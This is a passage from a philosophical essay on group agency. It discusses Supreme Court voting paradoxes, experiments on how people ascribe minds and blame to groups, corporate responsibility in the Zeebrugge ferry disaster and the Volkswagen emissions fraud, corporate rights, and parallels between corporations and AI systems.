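| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | no view given | no |
| Majority | yes (5–4) | yes (5–4) | no (5–3) | no (5–4) |

On the first question, the majority relied on the credible threat of violence from other prisoners. Chief Justice Rehnquist replied that Fulminante had formally agreed that he never said he was afraid or asked for protection. On the third, the majority thought that a full confession affects a jury more than almost any other evidence, and that the jury might have believed the second confession only because it had heard the first. Rehnquist thought the more detailed second confession was enough without the first.

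If the Court had followed its majorities on the three issues, it would have granted a new trial. If each justice had voted for the outcome their own reasoning supported, the conviction would have stood by five votes to four. The dilemma is the same as in the contract case. Five justices thought the confession was coerced, and five thought that a coerced confession would require a new trial here, but only four held both views.

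Justice Kennedy wrote that his view on coercion "does not command a majority" and that he would accept the opposite view, held by five of his colleagues, to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a case that could end in an execution. He then cast the deciding vote for a new trial, which Fulminante won five to four.

This is a real divergence of judgement, since the Court reached a result that five of its nine members opposed on their own reasoning. But no rule of the Court required that result. Scalia could have deferred to the majority on the third question, as Kennedy did on the first, but he didn't. Kennedy's opinion is consistent with two explanations. A critic such as Moen could attribute the result entirely to Kennedy's choice to defer. List and Pettit could answer that Kennedy was asking what the Court should say given what it had already decided, which is how they think members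 of a group agent have to reason.

### What judges usually do

Kennedy's vote was unusual but had a recent precedent. In *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas*, the Court had to decide whether a company could make a state share the cost of cleaning up pollution. Five justices thought the statute allowed this, and five thought the Constitution permitted Congress to allow it, but again only four held both views. Justice White argued at length that the statute did not allow it, then accepted the majority's reading and cast the deciding vote against the state. Scalia, who agreed with the majority about the statute but not about the Constitution, followed his own reasoning and dissented.

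The legal scholar John Rogers thought that White had harmed the law. In *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong*, Rogers (1991) looked for earlier cases in which a justice could have changed the result by deferring to colleagues on one issue. He found about 150 in which no justice did so. In 14 of these, or possibly 16, all the justices had stated their views on both issues, so the conflict is easy to see. He found only six other cases in which justices had apparently voted against their own analysis.

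The Supreme Court normally uses something like the conclusion-based procedure. The outcome then matches what most justices favour, but it can conflict with the majority's views on the underlying issues. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon*, a company challenged an order to give unions a list of its employees. Six justices thought that the labour board had made the underlying rule improperly, and five thought that an improperly made rule would require them to overturn the order. Only two held both views, so the order survived by seven votes to two.

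Legal scholars disagree about whether judges should keep voting for the result of their own reasoning. David Post and Steven Salop think a judge should always give way when a majority rejects an essential step in his argument. Rogers objected to this in *Issue Voting* in 1996, and to Kornhauser and Sager's metavotes, pointing out that the justices had overwhelmingly voted according to their own reasoning.

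### How often it happens

In *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010), Cohen compared earlier scholars' lists and concluded that they had found up to twenty voting paradoxes in the Supreme Court's history. One example is *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Congress had ordered a company that left the coal business in 1965 to pay for its former miners' health care. Four justices thought the law took the company's property unconstitutionally. Justice Kennedy rejected this argument but thought the law violated due process, and the other four rejected both arguments. The company won by five to four, although it lost by five to four on property and by eight to one on due process.

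Cohen adds eleven cases of a kind that others had overlooked or misclassified, in which the second issue is whether to keep an earlier decision. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation*, taxpayers wanted to challenge government spending that they thought promoted religion. Three justices would have kept the precedent but thought it didn't cover the case. Two thought it covered the case but would have overruled it, and the other four would have kept it and let the taxpayers sue. Seven justices therefore wanted to keep the precedent and six thought it allowed the lawsuit, but the taxpayers lost by five to four.

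Together these lists contain at most about thirty of the many thousands of cases the Court has decided. That share is far below the roughly 9% expected if three judges decided two issues by tossing coins, but the comparison is rough because many cases have only one serious issue or end unanimously.

The count also depends on how scholars read the opinions. In *Eastern Enterprises*, the four justices who accepted the property argument said they "need not address" due process. Cohen counts them as rejecting the due process argument because they were so dismissive of it. Some conflicts may never show in the record. Cohen reports that the scholars Michael Abramowicz and Maxwell Stearns think the justices in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, arranged their votes to avoid a paradox. Cohen also expects the total for all American courts to be considerably higher, since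 so many panels of judges hear appeals.

Justices may sometimes create the conflict on purpose. In nine of Cohen's eleven cases, the justices themselves raised the question of overruling the precedent, which neither party had put to the Court. A justice who dislikes the result a precedent requires could raise the question to avoid that result, without persuading any colleague. The opinions don't show whether any justice had this motive. But the possibility weakens the case for voting by issue, because a judge who can add an issue can change which majorities form.

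*Eastern Enterprises* is awkward for Pettit's argument that a group has to correct its inconsistent majorities. The Court didn't correct its own, and still told the company that it didn't have to pay. Its judgements guided action well enough in that case, although List and Pettit doubted that inconsistent judgements could. The difficulty comes later, when another judge wants to know what the decision means for a different law.

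A defender of group agency might say that the Court was a poor agent that day. Whether it should be a better one is a separate question, which Kornhauser and Sager took up again in *The Many as One* (2004). In their reply, *On the many as one*, List and Pettit ask how far public groups should try to speak with one voice. They note that nobody expects this of the people in a market, but we might expect it of a court or a legislature. Vote counts can't answer that question. They also can't establish that a court is an agent, because nine people who weren't acting as a group could also produce inconsistent majorities.

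### Choosing between reasons and conclusions

In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon tested what makes people prefer one voting method to the other. He asked 1,092 people to read about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new position that required someone both young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. She would therefore move if the administrators voted on each criterion separately, but stay if they voted on the whole profile.

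Each participant read one of four versions of the story. The position was either much coveted or one that nobody wanted, and the employee would have to accept the decision. In half of the versions, Bonnefon replaced "trilingual" with strong experience in managing teams, which young people seldom have. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, which method they agreed with more. The following shares gave a rating of 4 or 5, meaning that they preferred to vote on the separate criteria:

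| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Position nobody wants | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted position | 50% | 52% |

Overall, about 44% preferred to vote on the criteria. They were more likely to do so when this would give the employee a promotion (about 51%) than when it would force an unpleasant job on her (about 39%). Bonnefon compares this with the leniency of jurors, who tend to avoid convicting when there is no clear majority. People were also slightly keener on voting on the criteria when few candidates could meet both. His explanation is that a committee unlikely to find the ideal person will settle for somebody who meets each requirement in most members' eyes.

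Both effects are small. Whether the position was desirable accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in the ratings, and whether the criteria were compatible for about 0.5%. Simplicity mattered far more, accounting for about 16%. Most participants found voting on the whole profile simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it. However, Bonnefon asked about simplicity rather than varying it, so some people may have called a method simple because they already liked it. He also always described the vote on the whole profile first, which may have favoured it.

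The effect of desirability, though small, supports the worry about metavotes. Participants chose a method partly for the outcome it would produce, even though they had nothing to gain from that outcome. Real committee members often do have something to gain, so they would probably be more tempted to choose this way.

In two more experiments, reported in 2010, Bonnefon showed the same people judgements framed positively and negatively. The framing could reverse their preferred method, which led to large swings in the collective judgement they endorsed. So a group's final view may depend on how the question is worded as well as on what its members think.

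His 2011 review, *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, acknowledged that there was still very little data on how ordinary people deal with the problem. Participants in the 2007 experiment were spectators with no opinion of the employee and nobody to argue with. They also had to choose between two methods, so they couldn't ask the administrators to talk it over and reconsider, as List and Pettit's straw vote allows.

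### Wants that no member has

The argument for realism about group agents relies partly on how we explain what groups do, so it matters whether people treat a group as having a mind apart from those of its members. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) studied this in two experiments in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*. An account of the research published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a committee that had to choose some music. Participants overwhelmingly said that the committee wanted to play a certain kind of music and that none of its members did.

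This case has the same structure as the safety guard example, with music in place of the guard. It shows that people without training in philosophy can accept a description of a group whose goals diverge from its members' goals. But they may have been using "wanted" loosely, as we do when we say that a plant wants water, and the researchers acknowledge that the answers alone don't rule this out.

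In their second experiment, they therefore measured activity in brain regions that respond when people think about other people's mental states, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction. Participants read statements about what groups and individuals thought or wanted. They also predicted what groups and individuals would do, which makes people consider mental states without being prompted. In both tasks, the regions were about as active for groups as for individuals.

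This counts somewhat against the loose reading, but equal activity doesn't mean identical thinking. In *Common brain regions with distinct patterns of neural responses during mentalizing*, Contreras, Schirmer and colleagues also ran two brain-imaging experiments and found that thinking about groups and thinking about individuals use the same regions but produce different patterns within them. The two findings are compatible because a region can be equally active overall in both cases while its pattern of activity differs.

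Contreras and colleagues begin by stating that a group does not have a mind, then ask why people ascribe mental states to groups anyway. They scanned the people making these judgements, so their findings don't require groups to have minds. Readers presumably use much the same brain regions to work out what a fictional character like Hamlet wants.

### Group minds and members' minds

Waytz and Young (2012) found in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* that the more mind people ascribe to a group, the less they ascribe to its members. Stereotyping may be part of the reason, as they cite earlier research showing that people who think of a group as tightly knit see its members as more alike and less as individuals.

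List and Pettit's theory contains no such trade-off, since a company's goals can diverge from its clerks' goals only if both the company and the clerks have goals. The popular view is closer to Rovane's, on which a group becomes unified partly by making its members less unified. If people generally make this trade-off, they may be bad at noticing the cases that List and Pettit care about, because once they think of a bank as having a mind, they stop thinking about what its loan officers want.

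Wording may also affect how much mind people ascribe to groups. *The paradox of group mind* suggests that they ascribe little to "a group of people" but more to "people in a group", perhaps as much as to an individual. It also mentions earlier work on which mental states we ascribe to companies. It sounds natural to say that a company intends to release a product in January, but very odd to say that it feels great joy. This fits List's tentative view that group agents have no conscious experience.

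### Blaming a group for side effects

Joshua Knobe, one of Jenkins's co-authors, found that people are more willing to say that someone caused a side effect intentionally if it is harmful than if it is beneficial. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, found the same pattern for groups. They also found that people blame groups for bad side effects more readily than they praise them for good ones.

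Michael and Szigeti then ran four more experiments to find out whether people were really talking about the group's members. "The students are tall" describes each student, but "the students surrounded the building" describes them collectively, since no student could do that alone. The asymmetry persisted when participants ascribed intention, blame and praise to the group collectively. Michael and Szigeti conclude that ordinary people are collectivists about group intentions and about whether groups deserve blame or praise.

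Other researchers have since replicated two of these studies and found similar asymmetries in what people say a group knows and believes. But when they analysed the original data alongside their own, they found that some people treat the group as an agent in its own right, while many others seem to have only the members in mind.

The asymmetry also makes these answers a poor guide to a group's actual goals. Suppose a firm opens a mine purely for profit, knowing that the work will change a nearby river. People tend to say that the firm intended the change if the river gets dirtier, but not if it gets cleaner. On List's definition, the firm has the same goal in both cases, because only profit guides it and it would open the mine whatever happened to the river. People make the same distinction when one person owns the mine, so the asymmetry is no special reason to doubt that firms have intentions.

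## Corporate disasters, responsibility and the rights of corporations

People readily blame an imaginary mining firm for dirtying a river, but that doesn't show that a firm can deserve blame. Real disasters allow a closer test, because investigators can find out what each person did and then ask whether the blame those people deserve matches the harm. One of Pettit's examples is a ferry that capsized in 1987.

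### The open doors at Zeebrugge

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a cross-Channel car ferry, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Its designers had designed it for rapid loading, without watertight compartments, so the sea flooded the decks and the ship capsized within minutes. *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*, in The Maritime Executive, counts 459 passengers and 80 crew aboard. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, lists 193 deaths.

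The assistant boatswain, Mark Stanley, should have closed the doors but was asleep in his cabin. Barry Sheen, the judge who led the official investigation, blamed the captain, the first officer and Stanley. He also accused the owners, Townsend Thoresen, of "staggering complacency" and a "disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck*.

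Ferries had sailed with open bow doors before. UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, a shipping insurer's account of the inquiry, says that managers heard about some of these incidents, but nobody told the captains of the other ferries. Senior captains complained at meetings with managers, who did not take up their complaints. The inquiry found that nobody in management, from the directors down to the junior supervisors, had a sense of responsibility for running the ships.

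One request was for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were open. Management turned it down with a note, quoted in the same newspaper's *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line’s ‘Sloppiness’*, that read, "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?"

Whoever wrote the note overlooked that rare mistakes add up across a fleet. Suppose a company's ships make 10,000 sailings a year, and the crewman on duty forgets to close the doors only once in 10,000 sailings. Every crewman is extremely reliable, but the company should still expect one ship a year to sail with its doors open. If a light let the captain catch 99 out of 100 such mistakes, the company should expect one such sailing a century, an improvement no individual sailor could make by trying harder.

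When the inquiry's results came out, the chairman said the company had already changed its management and introduced new procedures since the disaster. The Transport Secretary, Paul Channon, announced safety measures, including criminal penalties, which he said he had based largely on Sheen's recommendations (Hansard 1988). The government also set up a permanent branch to investigate marine accidents. But List writes that, despite a complex legal aftermath, nobody bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to call for.

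Hardly anyone seems to have gained much. The company saved the price of some lights, while its passengers and crew sailed at a risk they didn't know about, and "reconstituted" presumably means that some managers lost their jobs. So the company clearly acted against the welfare of some of its members. The case is much weaker evidence that its goals differed from theirs, since nobody wanted to sail with the doors open, and nothing suggests that this was the company's goal.

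### The Volkswagen defeat devices

The Volkswagen emissions fraud, or Dieselgate, was deliberate. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, describes how engineers, at management's direction, developed "defeat devices" for the company's diesel cars. The devices switched on during emissions tests and made the engines seem cleaner than they were. Governments underestimated the pollution, and the company sold cars that did more damage to public health than legal ones would have. Strudler presumes that some people fell ill and some died.

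He stresses that the managers and engineers were "no rogues", because they acted in their official roles. They hid the scheme from almost everyone else at Volkswagen, including the people who fitted windscreens, cleaned floors or served lunch. His account is a philosopher's summary rather than a court's finding, and it doesn't establish how high up in the company people knew about the scheme.

The authorities took billions from Volkswagen. Payments that large reduce the value of a company's shares, but whether a shareholder gains or loses from a fraud depends on when they owned their shares. Suppose a deception adds 2 euros a year to the value of each share, and its discovery after four years takes away 20. Someone who owned a share from the start and sells it just before the discovery gains 8 euros. Someone who keeps theirs loses 12, and the person who bought just before the discovery loses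 20. Employees can also both gain and lose, since extra sales support jobs until a scandal threatens them.

Volkswagen is more likely than the ferry company to have had a goal that most of its members didn't share. The defeat device made the engine behave differently in emissions tests than on the road, which only makes sense as a way to sell cars that would otherwise fail the tests. But this could have been the goal of a few conspirators rather than of Volkswagen.

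### Responsibility gaps and fitness for blame

The ferry case may leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap. List adapts a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. There is a gap when a "merely minimal agent" does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A merely minimal agent is one that can act but that we don't hold responsible for its actions.

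List thinks that if we accept such gaps and treat the rest of the harm like storm damage, we overlook the important fact that the harm a company does comes from an agent's actions. Treating the company as more than a minimal agent would close the gap. But he warns against concluding that something is responsible merely because having somebody to blame would be convenient. We can't blame a hurricane for destroying a town just because no human is at fault.

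Pettit's argument therefore has to show that companies are the right sort of thing to blame. In List's version, an entity is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

1. Moral agency: it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
2. Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or at least reasonable access to it.
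3. Control: it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

A dog has goals but fails the first condition. A person whose captors kept her ignorant of the relevant facts may fail the second, and someone under an irresistible compulsion fails the third.

Companies can meet the first condition because "this product is too dangerous to sell" is a proposition like any other. A board can vote on it, and an ethics committee or compliance department can make sure the result affects what the company does. Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are conversable, meaning that we can give them reasons and expect reasons back. He concludes that they are fit to be held responsible for their actions, because conversable agents are.

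List argues that what matters is whether a company as a whole responds to moral reasons, however its members bring this about. He makes this point in reply to a possible objection that a company responds to such reasons only because the people in it do.

If Volkswagen is an agent, it seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. People build a device to cheat a test because they expect the car to fail without it, and the secrecy suggests that those involved knew what regulators would think. Nothing indicates that anybody forced the company to sell the cars.

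The ferry company meets two of the conditions fairly easily. It could have fitted the lights, and it had access to the relevant information because managers had received reports of earlier incidents. Its moral agency is less clear. The request for lights gave management a reason to act, and management refused in the note on the grounds that closing the doors was already somebody's job. That is a poor reason, but by giving it the company at least took part in an exchange of reasons. On the other hand, a company in which no manager feels responsible for safety may have no working procedure for asking whether its ships are safe. If that means it lacks moral agency, the worst-run companies escape blame because they are badly run.

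### Making companies fit for blame

One answer is that the ferry company had the capacity to judge its own conduct and didn't use it. We blame a driver who never thinks about pedestrians because he could. List and Pettit's book adds what List calls a "developmental rationale". Parents often hold a teenager responsible before she is fully responsible, because having to answer for what she does helps her become so. Similarly, blaming a company that has no proper means of judging its own conduct gives its members a reason to create them.

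List also wants governments to act before anything goes wrong. He proposes licensing powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they can show that they meet the conditions for responsibility. Regulators might also require them to have enough assets or insurance to pay for any harm. Under such a licensing rule, the ferry company might have had to show who checked the doors and what happened to captains' complaints before it carried any passengers.

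The ferry company's later behaviour is only weak evidence for the developmental rationale. It changed its management and procedures before Sheen published his findings, so his verdict didn't prompt the changes, though the company may have expected to be blamed. It had also lost a ship and damaged its reputation, so it would probably have made the same changes even if it cared only about costs. Even if the rationale justifies treating a company as responsible so that it improves, it doesn't show that the company deserved blame for what it did before.

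### Three ways to answer for a group's act

If the company is responsible, its members may still be responsible as well. List argues that we can't simply pass a group's actions on to everyone who contributed to them, because people may contribute unwittingly or unwillingly. He holds members responsible only to the extent that they played one of three roles:

- In an enacting role, somebody carries out the group's action knowingly, willingly and without coercion, for example as a manager or official.
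- In an authorising role, somebody permits it, for example as a director, owner or regulator.
- In an organisational-design role, somebody sets up the group or its rules, for example as a founder or policy maker.

At Volkswagen, the engineers who built the devices enacted the fraud, and the managers who directed them authorised it. The people who designed the company's internal checks may share the blame if those checks made the fraud easy to hide.

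The ferry's captain enacted the sailing, but with no light on the bridge he had no direct sign that the doors were open. He may still be to blame for not checking. Whoever refused the lights authorised a risky way of working, but could say that closing the doors was the crew's job. The directors come closest to the design role, because they ran a company that failed to pass warnings between ships. Each of them could say that somebody else was dealing with safety.

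Pettit uses such excuses to answer the objection that blaming a company is redundant once we have blamed its members. In *Responsibility Incorporated*, he argues that a company can be fully fit to be held responsible when its members are not, because they may have excuses that it lacks. For example, a manager may have the excuse that he didn't know about an earlier incident, but the company lacks that excuse if another manager had a report of it.

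It doesn't follow that there is always a gap. Sheen blamed three crew members and the whole of management, and if each manager deserves a large share of blame, little may be left for the company. The gap may be wider in a case List mentions, the 1986 Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart after a component failed in exceptionally cold weather, a danger that NASA's risk assessment hadn't identified. List allows that this may have been mainly a failure of the organisation rather than of particular people.

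### Who is Volkswagen?

Strudler objects to a different part of the argument. He is willing to assume that groups can have beliefs and intentions, and even that the discursive dilemma shows some group agents are distinct from their members, but he denies that any such agent in the Volkswagen affair is Volkswagen.

He asks which people make up the company. If only its managers do, then blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming the managers. If the ordinary employees do too, as List and Pettit suppose, something has to unite them with the people who planned the fraud, and he can't find anything that does.

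Strudler compares Volkswagen to a ship that three pirates have captured. They enslave the crew, decide together to sail south, and turn the wheel while the crew scrub the deck. The pirates may well be a group agent. But the crew didn't take part in the decision, authorise it or unwittingly help to carry it out, so they aren't part of the agent that turned the ship. Strudler thinks most Volkswagen workers were no more involved in the fraud than the crew were in turning the ship.

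Pettit answers that the other members commit themselves to standing behind what the company's spokespersons say. Strudler replies that employees have no reason to promise anything so broad. An electrician accepts orders about wiring, but she need not accept an order to serve lunch. She also has no authority over which cars the company makes, so she cannot hand that authority to the executives. Even if she had made a general promise, it would hardly cover crime.

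This argument doesn't depend on the fraud being secret. Strudler imagines a weapons manufacturer whose staff all know that its customers will use the weapons against a persecuted minority. A worker who desperately needs the money may keep her job while publicly protesting against the company. Perhaps she should resign, but she hasn't authorised the sales.

He finds French's decision structure no more helpful. He could draw up a chart with posts for Boris Johnson, the reader and himself, and a policy that lets him commit crimes. If he then painted graffiti on a city hall, the three of them wouldn't have done it together. French also requires the members to be employees, which seems arbitrary. If Gustav trims Volkswagen's trees as an employee, loses his job, and then trims the same trees as a contractor, his work would stop counting as an act of the corporation.

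The philosopher Michael Bratman divides an organisation into a kernel of people who set its rules and favour following them, and a penumbra of people who follow the rules for other reasons, such as pay. Strudler objects that Gustav the contractor also acts for reasons that come from the kernel. He has to get past security and ask the finance office for his money, much as a worker who fits car seats has to deal with various departments. Bratman's account fits managers, who negotiate with one another and help shape the rules. Strudler concludes that a large firm may well contain several group agents, such as one in accounting and another in research, and that none of them is the firm.

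### What a defender can say

Pettit's more recent account requires less of members. They need only acquiesce, as the invoice clerk does, foreseeing that their work will help the group. A worker who fits seats for the wage meets this condition, but so does Gustav, so the reply leaves the boundary of membership as blurred as Strudler found it. A defender could accept the blur, since we can say how high a mountain is even though we can't say exactly where it ends. Pettit's test for a group agent is whether the group has a settled way of responding to new circumstances, and that may have a clear answer even if the question of Gustav's membership doesn't.

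A defender can also question what follows from the pirate ship example. Strudler assumes that people belong to a group agent only if their wills are suitably connected to its plans. That is a good reason not to blame the seat-fitters for the fraud, but List and Pettit needn't blame them. On their theory, a group's action isn't automatically its members' action, so the company can be guilty even if most of the people in it are innocent.

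Strudler can still ask what blaming Volkswagen adds if a group of managers and engineers planned the fraud and deserve the blame for it. His redundancy objection is weaker in the ferry case. He tells us to look inside a firm for people who deliberate, plan and act together, but nobody at Townsend Thoresen planned to leave the doors open. He could answer that the managers were negligent together, which is close to what Sheen found. But he would then have to treat them as one agent, even though their main failing was that they didn't work together on safety.

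### Shielded managers and innocent shareholders

One worry is that guilty individuals might hide behind a guilty company. List replies that treating a company as a legal person doesn't absolve the directors, managers and employees who played one of the three roles he identifies. They may still go unpunished, since a prosecutor with limited time may prefer one large fine to ten difficult trials. List reports a referee's suggestion that professions could bar people found guilty of bad conduct, which would at least penalize the individuals directly.

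Another worry is that innocent people pay for the company's punishment. Strudler's own proposal doesn't avoid this. He wants to stop prosecuting corporations, but he would still take compensation from a company's funds when its managers commit crimes in the course of their work. He thinks shareholders accept this risk when they invest, perhaps up to the value of their shares.

Strudler's complaint is mainly about condemnation. Some legal scholars defend corporate convictions as a way of reaching guilty people inside a company when nobody can identify them. Strudler answers that a verdict against Volkswagen condemns the company or its whole workforce, not those people in particular. List and Pettit could reply that it condemns only the company. But the experiments on blame for side effects suggest that many people who blame a group have only its members in mind, so the public may not understand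 the verdict that way.

### Rights for the sake of individuals

*Corporations and Voting* argues that if corporations are moral agents, they have a right to vote. It relies on a principle from the political philosopher John Rawls that gives the vote to those who are subject to the law. List and Pettit can resist this argument because they base responsibilities and rights on different grounds.

List distinguishes a legal person, which has legal powers and duties, from a moral person, which matters for its own sake. He likewise distinguishes non-derivative rights, which rest on the moral importance of whoever has them, as human rights do, from derivative rights, which rest on some other good that they promote. A university, for example, needs to employ staff, sign contracts and own buildings to do work that benefits people, so we have reason to give it the rights to do these things even if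 it doesn't matter for its own sake.

List would give corporations only derivative rights, and only when those rights serve beings who do matter in themselves, such as humans and perhaps other living creatures. Giving corporations the vote would probably fail this test, because the people in companies can already vote, and anyone who could afford to set up a hundred companies would get a hundred more votes.

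Free speech is a harder case. In *Citizens United*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave companies fairly broad rights of free speech, which they can exercise by spending money. Under List's test, a court would have to ask whether people gain more from what companies tell them than they lose if corporate money drowns out other voices. It couldn't grant these rights just because a company is an agent with something to say.

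He denies corporations non-derivative rights because he thinks such rights require conscious experience, or at least the potential for it, and he finds no sign of either in existing companies. He considers a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which each member of a vast population imitates one neuron of a brain. Such a group might conceivably be conscious, but no company is organised remotely like that.

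Briggs (*The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, 2012) thinks that List and Pettit can use ideas from the philosophy of mind to show that groups are fit to bear legal rights and responsibilities, but she objects to their view of the value of granting them. This seems the right part of their argument to challenge, because the value of a derivative right depends entirely on its effects, and judging those effects requires evidence about law and business that a theory of agency can't supply.

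Schwartzman and Walt (2017), in *Morality, Ontology, and Corporate Rights*, argue that being an intentional agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to have moral entitlements. So even if social scientists must treat firms as agents to explain their behaviour, that doesn't settle what rights firms should have.

Critics also object to the book's chapter on corporate personhood. In it, List and Pettit divide earlier thinkers into those who thought that being a person depends on one's inner nature and those who thought it depends on what one can do, such as make and keep commitments. Critics say that this division doesn't fit the historical record and hides the political battles over the word "person". They also doubt that the theory helps to guard against corporate power, since the interests of individuals alone seem to decide which rights a company gets. List and Pettit could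 accept much of this last point, because on their view calling a company a person doesn't commit anyone to giving it any particular right.

### Do companies matter in themselves?

In *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?*, Silver (2018) thinks List and Pettit dismiss the possibility that corporations deserve moral consideration too quickly. He points out that they address it in an endnote, where they adopt the "working assumption" that groups lack whatever makes human beings distinctively valuable. The philosopher Kendy Hess gives more of an argument against the possibility. She thinks that rights protect those who are vulnerable to pleasant and painful experiences, such as hunger and humiliation, and that companies have no such experiences.

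Silver replies that philosophers disagree about what it takes to matter morally. Some require conscious experience or the ability to feel pleasure and pain, but others require intellectual abilities, the capacity to care, or only ends of one's own. He argues that anyone who believes in corporate agents should accept that these agents meet all five standards. He also falls back on a weaker claim about conscious experience, that we don't know companies lack it and too much is at stake to assume they do.

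Silver's simplest case uses the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor's view that anything with a good of its own, including plants and microscopic organisms, deserves some respect. Silver says a company benefits from gaining market share and is harmed by losing it. He doesn't think this is just another way of saying what is good or bad for its members, because an investment may benefit a company in the long run even if all its present shareholders, employees and customers leave before it pays off.

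The example shows that a company's good can differ from the good of its current members. It doesn't quite show that the good belongs to the company, because future shareholders, employees and customers may benefit instead. Silver also admits that companies may not deserve many of the rights that people value, and leaves open which rights they should have.

*Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (2025) agrees with Silver that corporations have moral standing but rejects his appeal to sentience. It argues that consciousness matters less than most philosophers suppose, and bases moral standing on computational intelligence tied to preferences. On that view, a fine large enough to destroy Volkswagen could count as a loss to Volkswagen as well as to its workers and shareholders. For List, the company's destruction would matter only because of its effects on them and on other people.

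## The argument that AI systems resemble group agents

A standard of computational intelligence applies to machines as well as to companies. List and Pettit had already used a robot to explain what makes a company an agent. We can also reverse the comparison and ask how much of what we know about companies holds for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make decisions.

### Corporations as artificial intelligence

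In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Kuipers (2012) writes that he sees very little risk of intelligent robots taking over the world. But he points out that we already share the world with artificial agents, namely corporations.

He starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. He thinks corporations qualify, since they have goals and use their resources to carry out plans. A corporation stores some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most of it is in the minds and skills of its staff. It reasons partly through fixed business processes and partly by having the right people check an idea against the corporation's goals before anyone acts on it.

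In 1985 Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs. Kuipers argues that this would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs were the same agent. The example doesn't show that Apple was anything more than its other senior managers, and Kuipers accepts that we can describe the firing as a political process among them. He thinks we can also describe it as Apple making a decision, and compares the process to neurons exciting and inhibiting one another until one signal dominates.

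Kuipers also suggests that some of a corporation's goals come from a process of survival. Corporations that fail to gather and protect wealth tend to disappear, so those that remain act as if they wanted to survive, whether or not anyone in them cares about surviving. He adds that "increasing shareholder value" really means increasing the corporation's own assets, and that the corporation would be in danger if many shareholders sold. This somewhat overstates the danger, because shareholders who sell to other investors take no money out of the company. A robot, by contrast, may have no drive to survive, because a human designed it.

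In 2021 List made the comparison more exact. Functionalist philosophers think different kinds of hardware can support the same kind of agency. People and animals run on biological hardware, and robots on electronic hardware. List suggests that group agents run on social hardware, which makes them a special case of artificial intelligence. He builds on Rohit Parikh's idea of "social software", according to which we can understand institutions such as voting systems as computations people carry out together.

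List supports the parallel by comparing two tests. Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by asking whether an observer could tell its answers from a person's. Dennett's test for agency is whether we can predict something well by treating it as an agent. List expects anything that passes one of these tests to do well on a suitable version of the other, and he thinks organised groups and sophisticated AI systems can both do so.

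List also mentions some more technical similarities. Group agents and AI systems both combine inputs from different sources, update their beliefs, and have to be reasonably consistent as a whole. He leaves these similarities for others to investigate, but they matter most for divergence, because his and Pettit's theorem is about combining inputs.

### Composing an agent and causing one

List concedes an important difference, which is that people make up a group agent but usually only cause an AI system to exist and behave as it does. He compares a system's designers to parents, who help make their daughter the person she is but aren't normally responsible for what she does as an adult. An AI system may need people less than a company does, since it can run with little or no human input once it has started. List thinks artificial evolution might one day produce systems that nobody designed.

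Because of this difference, an AI system's attitudes do not supervene on anyone's judgements, unlike a group's attitudes, which are fixed by its members' judgements and its organisation. If engineers train two copies of a program on the same data but start them from different random settings, the copies may disagree about a borderline loan application even though every human attitude behind them is the same.

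A referee suggested to List that his case for AI agency might be weaker than his case for group agency, because a theorem supports only the case for groups. List replied that the case for AI doesn't need one. If members' attitudes fix a group's attitudes, we may worry that the group's agency is nothing more than theirs, and the theorem answers that worry. The worry doesn't arise for an AI system, because people's attitudes only influence it.

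The reply is sound, but it makes the parallel less informative. It is surprising that a company can hold a view that all its members reject, because the company consists only of them and the way they are organised. But an AI system disagreeing with its designers is no more surprising than a daughter disagreeing with her parents.

The contrast is also less sharp in practice. A company's written fuel policy can outlast everyone who believed in it, and some AI systems depend on people the whole time they run. How much of List and Pettit's theory applies to a system therefore depends on how people's attitudes enter it. People may work beside the system in an organisation, rate its answers during training, or have written the text it learned from.

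### People and machines in one organisation

The theorem covers any procedure that turns members' consistent yes-or-no judgements into group judgements, whether the members are people or machines. Suppose two loan officers and a credit-scoring program vote on whether an applicant's income is steady, whether her debts are manageable, and whether to lend, which they should do only if both are true. Their votes can conflict just as the judges' votes did in the contract case.

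The bank's judgements then supervene on the officers' judgements and the program's outputs together, but not on the officers' judgements alone. If the supplier updates the program, the bank may start refusing people it would have accepted before, even though no one at the bank has changed their mind.

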